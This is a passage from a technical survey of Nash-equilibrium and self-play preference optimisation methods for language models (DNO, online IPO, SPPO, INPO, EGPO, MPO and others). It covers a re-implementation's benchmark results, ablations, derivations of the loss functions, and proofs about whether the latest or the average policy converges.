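Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description and ran it in the second half of 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, two open-weight models already trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and annotator. They used the UltraFeedback prompts and three rounds, and trained small add-on weight matrices instead of the full networks. They accepted a one-point margin only when the policy's answer beat the teacher's, and required two points between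 the policy's own answers. A run took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o.

The evaluation used the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4o's answers as the baseline, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
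| DPO on the existing dataset | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| **Mistral 7B:** starting model | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| DPO on the existing dataset | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

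Both models improved in every round and did better than with DPO on the existing dataset, so the basic result transfers to other starting models. After training, the 8B Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% with length control. However, the two were not compared head to head, and Tsai and colleagues mention that another method, SimPO, had already lifted a Llama 8B model above the 70B version on the public leaderboard. This kind of reversal therefore reflects the benchmark as much as DNO.

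Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. Between rounds two and three they grew by 40%, but the model's win rates against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, fell slightly. About 5% of the Llama model's final answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token generation limit. The rubric rewards concision, but the annotator evidently didn't penalise long answers enough to stop the growth.

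Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with open-weight annotators. The Llama model kept 62% of the length-controlled gain it had made with GPT-4o when Llama 3.1 70B was the annotator, and the Mistral model kept 82% with Mistral Large. Rating therefore doesn't require a proprietary model, although the team has no record of which model supplied the teacher's answers in these runs.

### Which steps matter?

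Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed individual steps in a separate set of runs with the Llama model. The opponent in the table is again GPT-4o.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
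| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The length-controlled losses range from 6 to 9 points. The model without look-back started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points below a full run from that checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy that no longer sees old pairs may repeat mistakes that earlier rounds had corrected, but they didn't check its answers for such mistakes.

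Raw win rates show a much weaker pattern, with three of the four variants within a point of the full procedure. The difference comes from the length adjustment, which raised the full procedure's score and lowered the others. The full procedure gave the longest answers in the table, so one would normally expect the adjustment to lower its score. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the adjustment for answers this long, so the 6 to 10 points are weaker evidence than they appear.

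Chance and small differences in setup could also produce effects of this size. The team trained each configuration only once. Two runs of the full procedure had different raw win rates, 48.3% for the main run and 41.8% for the reference run in the table. Choosing between two learning rates changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

The number of answers sampled from the policy made little difference. With one, three, five or seven per prompt, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%. The run with one sample scored 44.9%, even though it paired the policy's answers only with the teacher's and so had none of the comparisons between two policy answers that self-play requires. It also used about a tenth as many pairs as the run with five samples. The minimum rating margin mattered little too. In another set of runs, margins from one to five points gave win rates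 between 36.6% and 39.0%, although the number of pairs fell from about 149,000 to 1,800.

### What the teacher's answers contribute

In theory, including a teacher's answers should barely help the policy produce them. Win rates differ by at most one, so an exact update can multiply the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 this is about 22,000, which is negligible if the policy would generate the teacher's exact answer once in 10^100 attempts. The benefit has to come from generalisation, with the network learning features of the better answer and using them in the responses it generates.

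Good examples of those features matter most while the policy is weak. In the first round of the re-implementation, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average rating of 4.86 and the Llama model's 3.28. By the third round, the model's average was 0.26 points higher than the teacher's, and the share of pairs in which one of the model's answers won had risen from 49% to 72%. Consistent with this, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answers affects DPO much more than that of the rejected ones. A teacher improves the preferred answers when the policy can't yet write good ones itself.

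When Rosset and colleagues fine-tuned their model on preferred answers written by the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, its length-controlled win rate rose by less than one point. DPO on the existing dataset raised it by nearly nine points. The policy seems to learn more from training on better and worse answers together than on the better ones alone.

Training also works better when the teacher's answer can be labelled the loser. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, always labels the teacher's answer the winner, without consulting an annotator. Rosset and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 16.2% with this rule, compared with 22.6% for DNO. As the policy improves, the rule more often labels the better answer as the loser. By the end of Rosset and colleagues' three rounds, the policy's answer beat the teacher's in 64% of newly built pairs.

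A milder variant consults the annotator but keeps only the pairs that the teacher wins. In the 2024 experiments, this lowered the length-controlled win rate by one point and the uncontrolled rate by almost six. In the re-implementation, the losses were six and three points. Both teams rank the three rules in the same order on length-controlled win rates, but their results differ on how much the policy gains from training on pairs it wins.

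GPT-4o's bias toward text like its own might also explain these results. Language models tend to rate such text more highly, and GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the two opponents. With such a bias, removing its answers from training would lower the score even if the resulting model was just as useful. Tsai and colleagues name a judge from outside the GPT family as one of the most important missing checks, and they have no human ratings. They also didn't test whether a single round of DPO on the first round's pairs, with the same amount of training, would have done as well as three rounds.

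The results don't show how DNO ranks against the most similar methods, SPPO and online DPO. Tsai and colleagues tuned their versions of those two only by choosing between two learning rates, and both finished below the untrained Llama model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. The researchers draw no conclusions about either method from these runs, and they didn't test how DNO handles cyclic preferences.

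## What other loss functions solve the same game?

DNO carries out a self-play update by minimising a cross-entropy loss on a batch of pairs. Online IPO, SPPO and INPO use a squared error instead. All four start from the same kind of update, in which the policy takes a limited step towards responses that beat an opponent.

### The common template

Let ν be the opponent and let α be the anchor, the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance. With step size η, and leaving out the prompt, the next policy maximises

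η P(π ≻ ν) − KL(π ‖ α).

As before, the solution multiplies the anchor's probabilities by an exponential:

π⁺(y) = α(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ν)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives

log[π⁺(y)/α(y)] = η P(y ≻ ν) − log Z.

The log-ratio on the left-hand side measures how much more likely the update makes a response. Training a network to match the right-hand side by regression would require Z and the exact win rate P(y ≻ ν), neither of which a developer can compute.

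As in DPO and DNO, subtracting one response's log-ratio from another's cancels the normalising constant Z. If h(y, y′) is the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′, then the target policy satisfies h(y, y′) = η [P(y ≻ ν) − P(y′ ≻ ν)].

The win rates can go too, if both responses come from the opponent. The annotator compares them once, and training minimises

E[(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²],

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. This loss has the same minimiser as a regression on the exact win rates, although it contains only single verdicts.

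The A-B-C game shows why. Against a uniform opponent, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than those of B and C, so the target puts A's log-ratio 0.1η above theirs. When the targets come from verdicts on pairs, the average target puts A η(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3η above B, because A beats B 80% of the time. By the same calculation, B should be 0.2η above C, and C should be 0.1η above A. No policy can satisfy all three, because the differences around a loop must add up to zero. The least-squares compromise puts A 0.1η above B and C, which is the right answer. In general, a response's average target against random responses from ν is η(P(y ≻ ν) − 1/2) under either loss, and the compromise depends only on these averages.

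The shortcut fails if the pair comes from anywhere else. Zhou and colleagues handle that case by drawing a third response from the opponent and comparing each response in the pair with it, which takes three responses and two verdicts. Their method, EGPO, samples pairs uniformly from all sensible responses. They approximate this by generating text at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

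The anchor α determines which game the method solves. If α is the current policy π_t, as in SPO and DNO, nothing holds the policy near the reference policy μ in the long run, and the target of repeated updates is the equilibrium of the original game. If the anchor includes μ, the target is the regularised equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes the regularised equilibrium as the target of every Nash learning algorithm, but this is true only of those whose anchor includes μ.

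### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 as an alternative to DPO for a fixed dataset. It finds the best reply, with a KL penalty, to whichever policy wrote the data. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, changed only the source of the pairs. In online IPO the current policy writes both responses, so it becomes the opponent. The anchor is μ and the step size is 1/τ, which gives the loss

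E[(log[π(y_w)/μ(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/μ(y_l)] − 1/(2τ))²].

With τ = 0.1, each verdict pulls the difference in log-ratios towards 5 in the winner's favour. If the two responses win equally often, the pulls balance at zero and training favours neither response.

To see where training can stop, hold the sampled pairs fixed for a moment. By the template, the loss is then lowest at the policy proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_old)/τ), where π_old is the policy that wrote the pairs. Training comes to rest only when the policy being trained already equals this target, so that π = π_old and

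π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The regularised equilibrium is the only solution to this equation. A loss designed for a fixed dataset therefore solves the game when the policy being trained generates the data.

Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as that of Nash-MD-PG with self-play. Online IPO may have less noisy gradients, because it adjusts the probabilities of both responses after each comparison, while Nash-MD-PG adjusts only one. Neither result shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimiser of the loss, but the data change whenever the policy does, so it is more precisely a point where the average update is zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, object that it remains unclear how effectively gradient steps minimise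 such an objective.

Each prompt needs two responses and one comparison. When a preference model makes the comparison, Calandriello and colleagues use its probability directly. If the model gives y a 70% chance of winning, the loss counts y as the winner with weight 0.7 and as the loser with weight 0.3, which removes the noise of a single yes-or-no label.

IPO-MD draws both responses from Nash-MD's mixture of the current policy and μ. It has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG but can take a different path there, because it averages its gradient over responses from the mixture, while Nash-MD-PG averages over responses from the current policy.

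In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues trained a summariser with 770 million parameters, using a preference model with three billion, and had PaLM 2 judge the summaries. Online IPO won 62% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG, averaged over three training runs of each. Since the two methods aim at closely related policies, the lead probably reflects less noisy gradients or better-suited settings. Against IPO-MD, online IPO won 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so sampling from the mixture brought no measurable benefit. The researchers conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because distance from equilibrium depends on the best possible opponent and they compared only a few methods.

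### SPPO: one response at a time

SPPO uses the current policy as both anchor and opponent, like SPO and DNO. Instead of subtracting two equations to remove Z, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* replaces log Z with the constant η/2. Each response then has its own target:

(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))².

P̂ is the response's estimated win rate, averaged over comparisons with a few samples from π_t. The response's probability should rise if P̂ is above one half, fall if it is below, and stay the same if it is exactly one half.

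SPPO gives each response a target because a pairwise loss controls only the difference between two log-ratios. Training can widen that difference by making the loser much less likely while the winner becomes no more likely, or even less likely. Pal and colleagues had already found that DPO does this. SPPO's loss separately pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down.

Replacing log Z with a constant introduces an error. In the A-B-C game with a uniform policy and η = 1, the exact value of log Z is 0.501, so the constant 0.5 is nearly exact. But the experiments used η = 1,000. A response with a win rate of 0.6 then has a target log-ratio of 100, which would make it e^100 times as likely. Responses that win more than half the time often make up a large share of what the policy already writes, and they can't all become that much more likely, because probabilities sum to one.

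Training probably never gets close to such targets in one pass over the data at a small learning rate. In that case the loss acts mainly as a policy gradient, which raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half. The paper calls SPPO a "semi-online" policy gradient method because it collects responses once per round instead of at every step.

The convergence theorem covers a different version of the algorithm. In that version, each round minimises the loss exactly, using the true Z, and η is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The average policy's exploitability in the original game then shrinks as 1/√T, as it does for SPO.

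Estimating win rates is the most demanding step. The experiments sampled five responses per prompt, which form ten pairs, and used PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the annotator. Training used only the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores. In 2024, three rounds of training raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 28.5%.

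The accuracy of the win rates seems to have mattered little. When the developers estimated P̂ from only the best and worst responses, the final length-controlled win rate was 28.3%. This didn't save any comparisons, because they still ranked all five responses to find those two. *S-SPPO* (2026) keeps SPPO's framework but adjusts each win rate's distance from one half according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

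### INPO: two anchors and no win rates

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, combines IPO's single verdicts with updates in rounds. The opponent is the current policy, and the anchor is a geometric mixture of the current policy and μ:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is the ordinary mirror descent update described earlier as an alternative to Nash-MD. Because the mixture is only an anchor, training requires only the probabilities that π_t and μ give to existing responses, not text generated from the mixture.

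The log-ratio difference from the template becomes

h_t(y_w, y_l) = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ητ log[μ(y_w)/μ(y_l)] − (1 − ητ) log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)],

and the loss is again the average of (h_t − η/2)². In principle, each prompt needs two responses from π_t and one verdict.

Zhang and colleagues prove two results for exact updates in the regularised game. The average policy's duality gap shrinks as 1/√T. The latest policy also converges if the step size falls over time, with

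KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)).

C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, where B limits the absolute value of any policy's log-ratio to μ during training. If C = 1, the bound has the same form as Nash-MD's but is four times as large, which weakens the theoretical case for playing against a mixture.

Zhou and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues assume such a B without verifying it. The assumption holds for exact updates starting from μ. Each update multiplies the existing differences between log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the differences never exceed 1/τ. B is therefore at most 1/τ, and C equals 1. This bound is not guaranteed for a neural network that only approximates the updates.

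*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) improves the average policy's dependence on T from 1/√T to 1/T. Its method, ONPO, uses optimistic mirror descent, in which each step includes a prediction of the next round's payoffs.

The experiments differ from the derivation. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, and a knockout tournament finds the best and the worst. Four comparisons split the responses into winners and losers, three more among the winners find the best, and three among the losers find the worst. An eleventh comparison is between the best and the worst, and training uses the pair only if the best response wins that comparison too.

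This takes far fewer queries than the 28 needed to compare all pairs, and it gives clear training examples. But the proof that single verdicts can replace win rates requires two random responses from π_t, and the best and worst of eight are not random, so the constant η/2 is no longer the right target for the mirror descent update. The eleventh comparison also removes evidence of cycles. If the preferences put all eight responses in a strict order, the overall winner would always beat the overall loser, so a reversed result implies a tie or a cycle in the tournament.

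The main experiment, from 2024, started with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used a preference model of the same size. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 16.0% to 42.6%, a strong result for a model of that size at the time. Without μ in the anchor, the win rate still reached 41.6%, so the part of the loss that defines the regularised game contributed little to the score.

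### Changing the penalty

Tsai and colleagues list RSPO among the game-based methods and credit it to Tang and colleagues (2026). RSPO changes the regulariser, the penalty that ties the policy π to μ, so it changes the game as well as the loss. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ μ), is high when π often gives responses that μ rarely gives, but it allows π to give zero probability to responses that μ gives. The reverse, KL(μ ‖ π), is infinite if π gives any of those responses zero probability.

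With the reversed penalty, the best reply to an opponent ν is no longer an exponential. It becomes

π(y) = τ μ(y) / (c − P(y ≻ ν)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting no longer leaves a simple difference in win rates. Mirror descent offers a way round this, because a developer can keep π_t as the anchor and subtract the slope of the new penalty from each response's payoff. INPO's update already does this for the usual penalty, which is how μ enters its anchor. But each penalty has its own equilibrium, so a proof of convergence for one says nothing about how well the resulting policy does in a game with another.

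### Why online DPO is different

Online DPO, like online IPO, trains on pairs from the current policy and keeps μ as the reference. The two differ only in the shape of the loss. Online IPO's squared error moves the difference in log-ratios towards 1/(2τ), reducing it if it grows larger. DPO's logistic loss on a single verdict always favours a larger difference, so the difference stops growing only when verdicts in the other direction balance it.

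As a result, the two methods converge to different policies. Suppose there are only two responses, A beats B 80% of the time, and μ is uniform. Online DPO stops when β times the difference in log-ratios equals log 4, the log-odds of an 80% win rate. Online IPO stops when τ times that difference equals 0.3, the amount by which A's win rate exceeds B's against any mixture of the two. With β and τ both set to 1, online DPO answers A 80% of the time and online IPO 57%. If A always beat B, online IPO would stop at 62%, while online DPO would keep moving towards always answering A.

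Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the resting points of online DPO and online IPO coincide only if each response wins half the time. They also prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that scores explain the preferences perfectly, the RLHF solution (the policy that maximises a penalised score) is a resting point of online DPO. Online DPO can therefore stay at that policy, whereas the target of online IPO is still the regularised equilibrium.

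The practical difference is smaller when preferences are weak. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so online DPO with penalty β behaves much like online IPO with τ = β/4. In the A-B-C game, online DPO with β = 0.4 has a resting point within half a percentage point of the regularised equilibrium for τ = 0.1, despite the cycle. Online DPO can respond to cycles because it keeps collecting new comparisons of its own responses, but it has no general guarantee of solving the game.

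This difference in scale may also explain why online IPO's score fell much faster than online DPO's as the penalty grew in Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation experiment. The same number represents a penalty at least four times as strong in online IPO. The two methods performed similarly under small penalties, and when the penalty was tuned separately for each, online IPO still won 61% of their direct comparisons.

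### The methods compared

The last column gives each method's theoretical result, assuming exact updates. EGPO differs from INPO mainly in its opponent. It takes a trial step from the current policy, then returns to the current policy and updates it against the policy that the trial step produced.

| Method | Opponent | Anchor | Loss or update | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of π_t and μ | The same mixture | Mirror descent step; policy gradient in practice | Latest policy converges, regularised game |
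| SPO | π_t | π_t when run with Hedge | Any no-regret update | Average policy converges, original game |
| DNO | π_t | π_t | Cross-entropy on win-rate differences; DPO loss in practice | Average policy converges, original game |
| Online IPO | Current policy | μ | Squared error on pairs | Resting point is the regularised equilibrium |
| IPO-MD | Mixture of current policy and μ | μ | Squared error on pairs | Resting point is the best reply to the mixture |
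| SPPO | π_t | π_t | Squared error on single responses | Average policy converges, original game |
| INPO | π_t | Mixture of π_t and μ | Squared error on pairs | Latest policy converges, regularised game |
| EGPO | Policy after a trial step | Mixture of π_t and μ | Squared error on pairs, with separate opponent samples | Latest policy converges, both games |
| Online DPO | Current policy | μ | Logistic loss on pairs | RLHF solution is a resting point if Bradley–Terry holds |

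## Does training settle at the equilibrium or circle around it?

Plain self-play, the update behind SPO, DNO and SPPO, guarantees only that the average of all the policies in a run approaches the equilibrium. The latest policy, which developers usually keep, can circle around the equilibrium and even drift away from it. Researchers have found several ways to make the latest policy converge, but their proofs rely on assumptions that language models mostly don't meet, and experiments on language models haven't measured convergence directly.

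### The trouble with averages

To use the average policy, a developer would pick one saved checkpoint at random for each prompt and generate the whole response from it. This takes no more computation per response than running a single model, but every checkpoint has to be ready to run. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 16 terabytes. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives this burden as a main reason for wanting the latest policy to converge. Some users would also get answers from the earliest, least trained checkpoints.

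DNO's few checkpoints would be easy to keep, but the guarantee rules nothing out after so few rounds. Even with only three possible responses, SPO's bound on exploitability after six rounds is 1.7, and exploitability can never exceed 1.

### Why plain self-play circles

The plain self-play update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over responses from the equilibrium π* gives the change in the KL divergence from π* to the current policy:

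KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t).

Suppose the equilibrium π* is fully mixed, meaning that it uses every response, as in the A-B-C game. Every response then wins exactly half the time against π*, so P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2 whatever the current policy π_t is. Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over π_t's own responses. By Jensen's inequality, Z_t is at least the exponential of η times the average win rate, which is one half because π_t is compared with itself. So log Z_t is at least η/2, which means the KL divergence never decreases and stays the same only if the policy is already at an equilibrium.

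The table follows the A-B-C game from a uniform start with η = 5, a large step that makes the pattern easy to see. The equilibrium is 33.3% A, 16.7% B and 50% C.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.09 | 56.7% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.12 | 55.5% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 17.6% | 25.1% | 0.15 | 52.8% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 9.3% | 27.1% | 0.19 | 54.5% |
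| 7 | 34.7% | 1.3% | 64.0% | 0.28 | 53.2% |
| 11 | 8.1% | 6.7% | 85.2% | 0.36 | 64.6% |
| 16 | 12.7% | 72.7% | 14.6% | 0.69 | 70.3% |
| 18 | 62.8% | 33.8% | 3.4% | 1.01 | 59.8% |

The policy first favours A, then C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. Each loop is wider than the last. The best rival's win rate against the policy rises and falls, so the policy can become harder to beat for a few updates while its KL divergence from the equilibrium grows.

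The average of the first 18 policies, starting with the uniform one, does much better. It is 29% A, 22% B and 49% C, and no rival beats it more than 51.7% of the time. A smaller step slows the circling but doesn't stop it. With η = 1, a loop close to the equilibrium takes about 63 updates and drifts outwards less, but the KL divergence still never falls.

The argument doesn't apply if one response beats all the others. The equilibrium then wins more than half the time against any policy that still uses other responses, and small enough steps move the policy towards it. If some responses beat each other in a cycle and the rest lose to them, self-play can approach the equilibrium while it drops the losing responses, then start circling among those that remain.

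### A penalty stops the circling but moves the target

A KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy μ pulls the policy inwards at every step. If this pull is stronger than the outward drift, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. Nash-MD and INPO both have proofs of this, in which the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T updates.

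Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, derive a much faster rate for the ordinary mirror descent update that INPO uses. If the step size η is at most τ/(τ² + 1/2), then

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^T KL(π*_τ ‖ μ),

where π*_τ is the regularised equilibrium and training starts from μ. Researchers call this linear convergence, because the error shrinks by a constant factor per update and so falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The starting divergence is at most 1/(2τ), as shown earlier. For τ = 0.1, about 630 updates therefore guarantee a KL divergence of 0.01, compared with 80,000 under Nash-MD's bound. For τ = 0.01 the figures are about 85,000 and eight million.

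This result also explains a discrepancy in the work of Zhou and colleagues. They list mirror descent as converging only when its policies are averaged, but in their simulations with larger penalties, its latest policy converged about as fast as that of their own method, EGPO.

The condition on the step size is stricter than necessary, but some limit is needed. In the A-B-C game with τ = 0.01, the condition allows steps up to 0.02, but the policy spirals away from the regularised equilibrium only at steps above about 2. With τ = 0.1, the two limits are about 0.2 and 9.

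The remaining problem is that training converges to the equilibrium of a different game. In the regularised game no rival earns more than one half against π*_τ, which for the original game means only that

P(π′ ≻ π*_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

If a rival always gives the same response, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that response's probability under μ. A response of a few dozen words can easily have a probability of e^(−50), and with τ = 0.01 the limit is then 100%. The penalty therefore protects the policy against rivals that stay near the reference, but gives no guarantee against a rival with an unusual response that the annotator strongly prefers.

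### Moving the reference policy

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) and the convergent meta alignment algorithm (COMAL) both keep the penalty but update the reference policy. They solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. Wang and colleagues, who introduced MPO, call the reference a magnet. COMAL can use INPO or another method to solve each regularised game.

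To see why this works, write π_t for the current reference and π_{t+1} for the equilibrium of the game regularised towards it. By the formula for a regularised equilibrium,

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ) / Z.

This is the plain self-play step with η = 1/τ, except that the win rates are measured against the next policy instead of the current one. That change turns Jensen's inequality around. Solving for π_t and summing over responses shows that 1/Z is the average of exp(−P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ) over responses from π_{t+1}, which is at least exp(−1/(2τ)). So log Z is at most 1/(2τ). An equilibrium wins at least half the time against π_{t+1}, and the change in KL divergence is therefore

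log Z − P(π* ≻ π_{t+1})/τ ≤ 1/(2τ) − 1/(2τ) = 0.

The KL divergence from the equilibrium now never rises, however strong the penalty is. Optimisation researchers call this the proximal point method.

Both papers prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but neither theorem gives the number of reference updates this takes. Liu and colleagues also show that solving each regularised game approximately is enough, as long as each stage makes sufficient progress. Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so that equilibrium would sometimes have to answer with gibberish.

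To save memory, MPO's practical version keeps one frozen copy of the policy and uses it as both the reference and the opponent until the next update. Each stage therefore trains a best reply to an old version of the policy instead of solving a game. A stage run to completion is exactly the plain self-play step with η = 1/τ, so the practical version loses the theoretical version's protection against circling. Stopping each stage early makes the steps smaller, which slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

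### Looking one step ahead

The proximal point update needs the next policy's win rates before that policy exists. One workaround, called the extragradient method or mirror prox, is to take a trial step, measure win rates against the resulting policy, and use them to take the real step from the original policy.

In the A-B-C game, with η = 5 and no penalty, the trial step from the uniform policy gives 45.2% A, 27.4% B and 27.4% C. C does better than B against this trial policy, although the two do equally well against the uniform policy. The real step uses the win rates against the trial policy and gives 44.8% A, 22.7% B and 32.5% C. The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.087 to 0.066, and a second update brings it to 0.052. Two plain self-play updates would have raised it to 0.154.

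EGPO applies this idea to the regularised game. Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy's KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. They also show that with a small enough penalty, the latest policy reaches a chosen exploitability ε in the original game after a finite number of updates. Random noise in the win rates adds an error floor but doesn't slow the approach to it.

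The weakness is that the step size can't exceed 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n possible responses. With τ = 0.01, reducing the error bound tenfold takes about 1,600 updates for three responses and 460,000 for a thousand. A language model has so many possible responses that the permitted step is practically zero.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) remove this dependence on n in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, the first version of their proximal-point paper. Their algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, also takes two steps per update, but it solves each step exactly with the KL penalty included. The error shrinks in proportion to (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2) after N queries, so a tenfold reduction at τ = 0.01 takes about 230 queries for any number of responses. Each query requires the exact win rates of all responses against a policy, which no language model can supply.

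In the later version of the paper, Tiapkin and colleagues analyse a network whose updates are estimated from samples. They prove that the latest policy converges under self-play with policy gradients, but only if the penalty is strong enough. Adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, in the style of the proximal point method, removes that requirement. With varying prompts, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

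Of these proofs, this one comes closest to real training. It covers policies that depend non-convexly on their parameters, but requires that small changes in the parameters always have a noticeable effect on the output probabilities. Large networks probably don't meet this requirement, because their weights can change in many directions with almost no effect on the output.

### Convergence without a penalty

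A trial step doubles the number of comparisons. Optimistic methods such as ONPO avoid this by using the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's. ONPO's faster convergence rate applies only to the average policy, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* states that the latest policy may not converge in the game without penalties. The algorithm still returns the latest policy, as is common practice.

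Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), whose exact update is the same as ONPO's. They prove that, after an initial burn-in period, the latest policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability and the step size is small enough.

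The burn-in exists because self-play can almost eliminate a response that is part of the equilibrium. Suppose a response's probability has fallen to e^(−20) and its win rate is now ten percentage points above the average. With η = 1, its probability grows by a factor of about e^0.1 per update, so it takes about 200 updates to recover.

An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues (2020) required a unique equilibrium, and its bound on the burn-in grew exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium. In the A-B-C game, ε is 1/6 and that bound includes a factor of 3^24, or about 280 billion. The corresponding factor in the new bound is n²/ε⁶, or about 420,000. This factor still grows quickly. With 100 responses, ε is at most 0.01 and the factor is at least 10^16. Chen and colleagues don't believe the new bound is tight, but they cite a 2024 result that convergence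 can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of algorithms including OMWU, even with two actions per player.

The requirement that an equilibrium use every response is restrictive. It fails if even one response loses to all the others. It also fails for almost every table of preferences over an even number of responses, because each response would have to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium mix, and for an even number those equations usually have no solution. It can fail for an odd number too.

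The table compares results for exact updates, except where it mentions samples. T is the number of updates, and n is the number of possible responses.

| Method | Game | Which policy converges | Rate | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Original | Average | Exploitability ~ 1/√T | Step size ~ 1/√T |
| Mirror descent, fixed reference | Regularised | Latest | (1 − ητ/2)^T | η ≤ τ/(τ² + 1/2) |
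| MPO | Original | Latest | None given for the outer loop | Each regularised game nearly solved |
| COMAL | Original | Latest | None given for the outer loop | An equilibrium uses every response the initial policy can write |
| EGPO | Regularised | Latest | (1 − ητ)^T | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) |
| EGPO, small penalty | Original | Latest | Exploitability ε in ~ n/ε updates | Uniform reference policy |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularised | Latest | (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2) in N queries | Exact solution of each step |
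| Self-play with proximal point | Regularised | Latest | Error ε in ~ 1/ε⁴ samples | Parameter changes affect the output enough |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Exploitability ~ 1/T | Small fixed step size |
| OMWU | Original | Latest | Linear after burn-in | An equilibrium uses every response |

### Tests on small games

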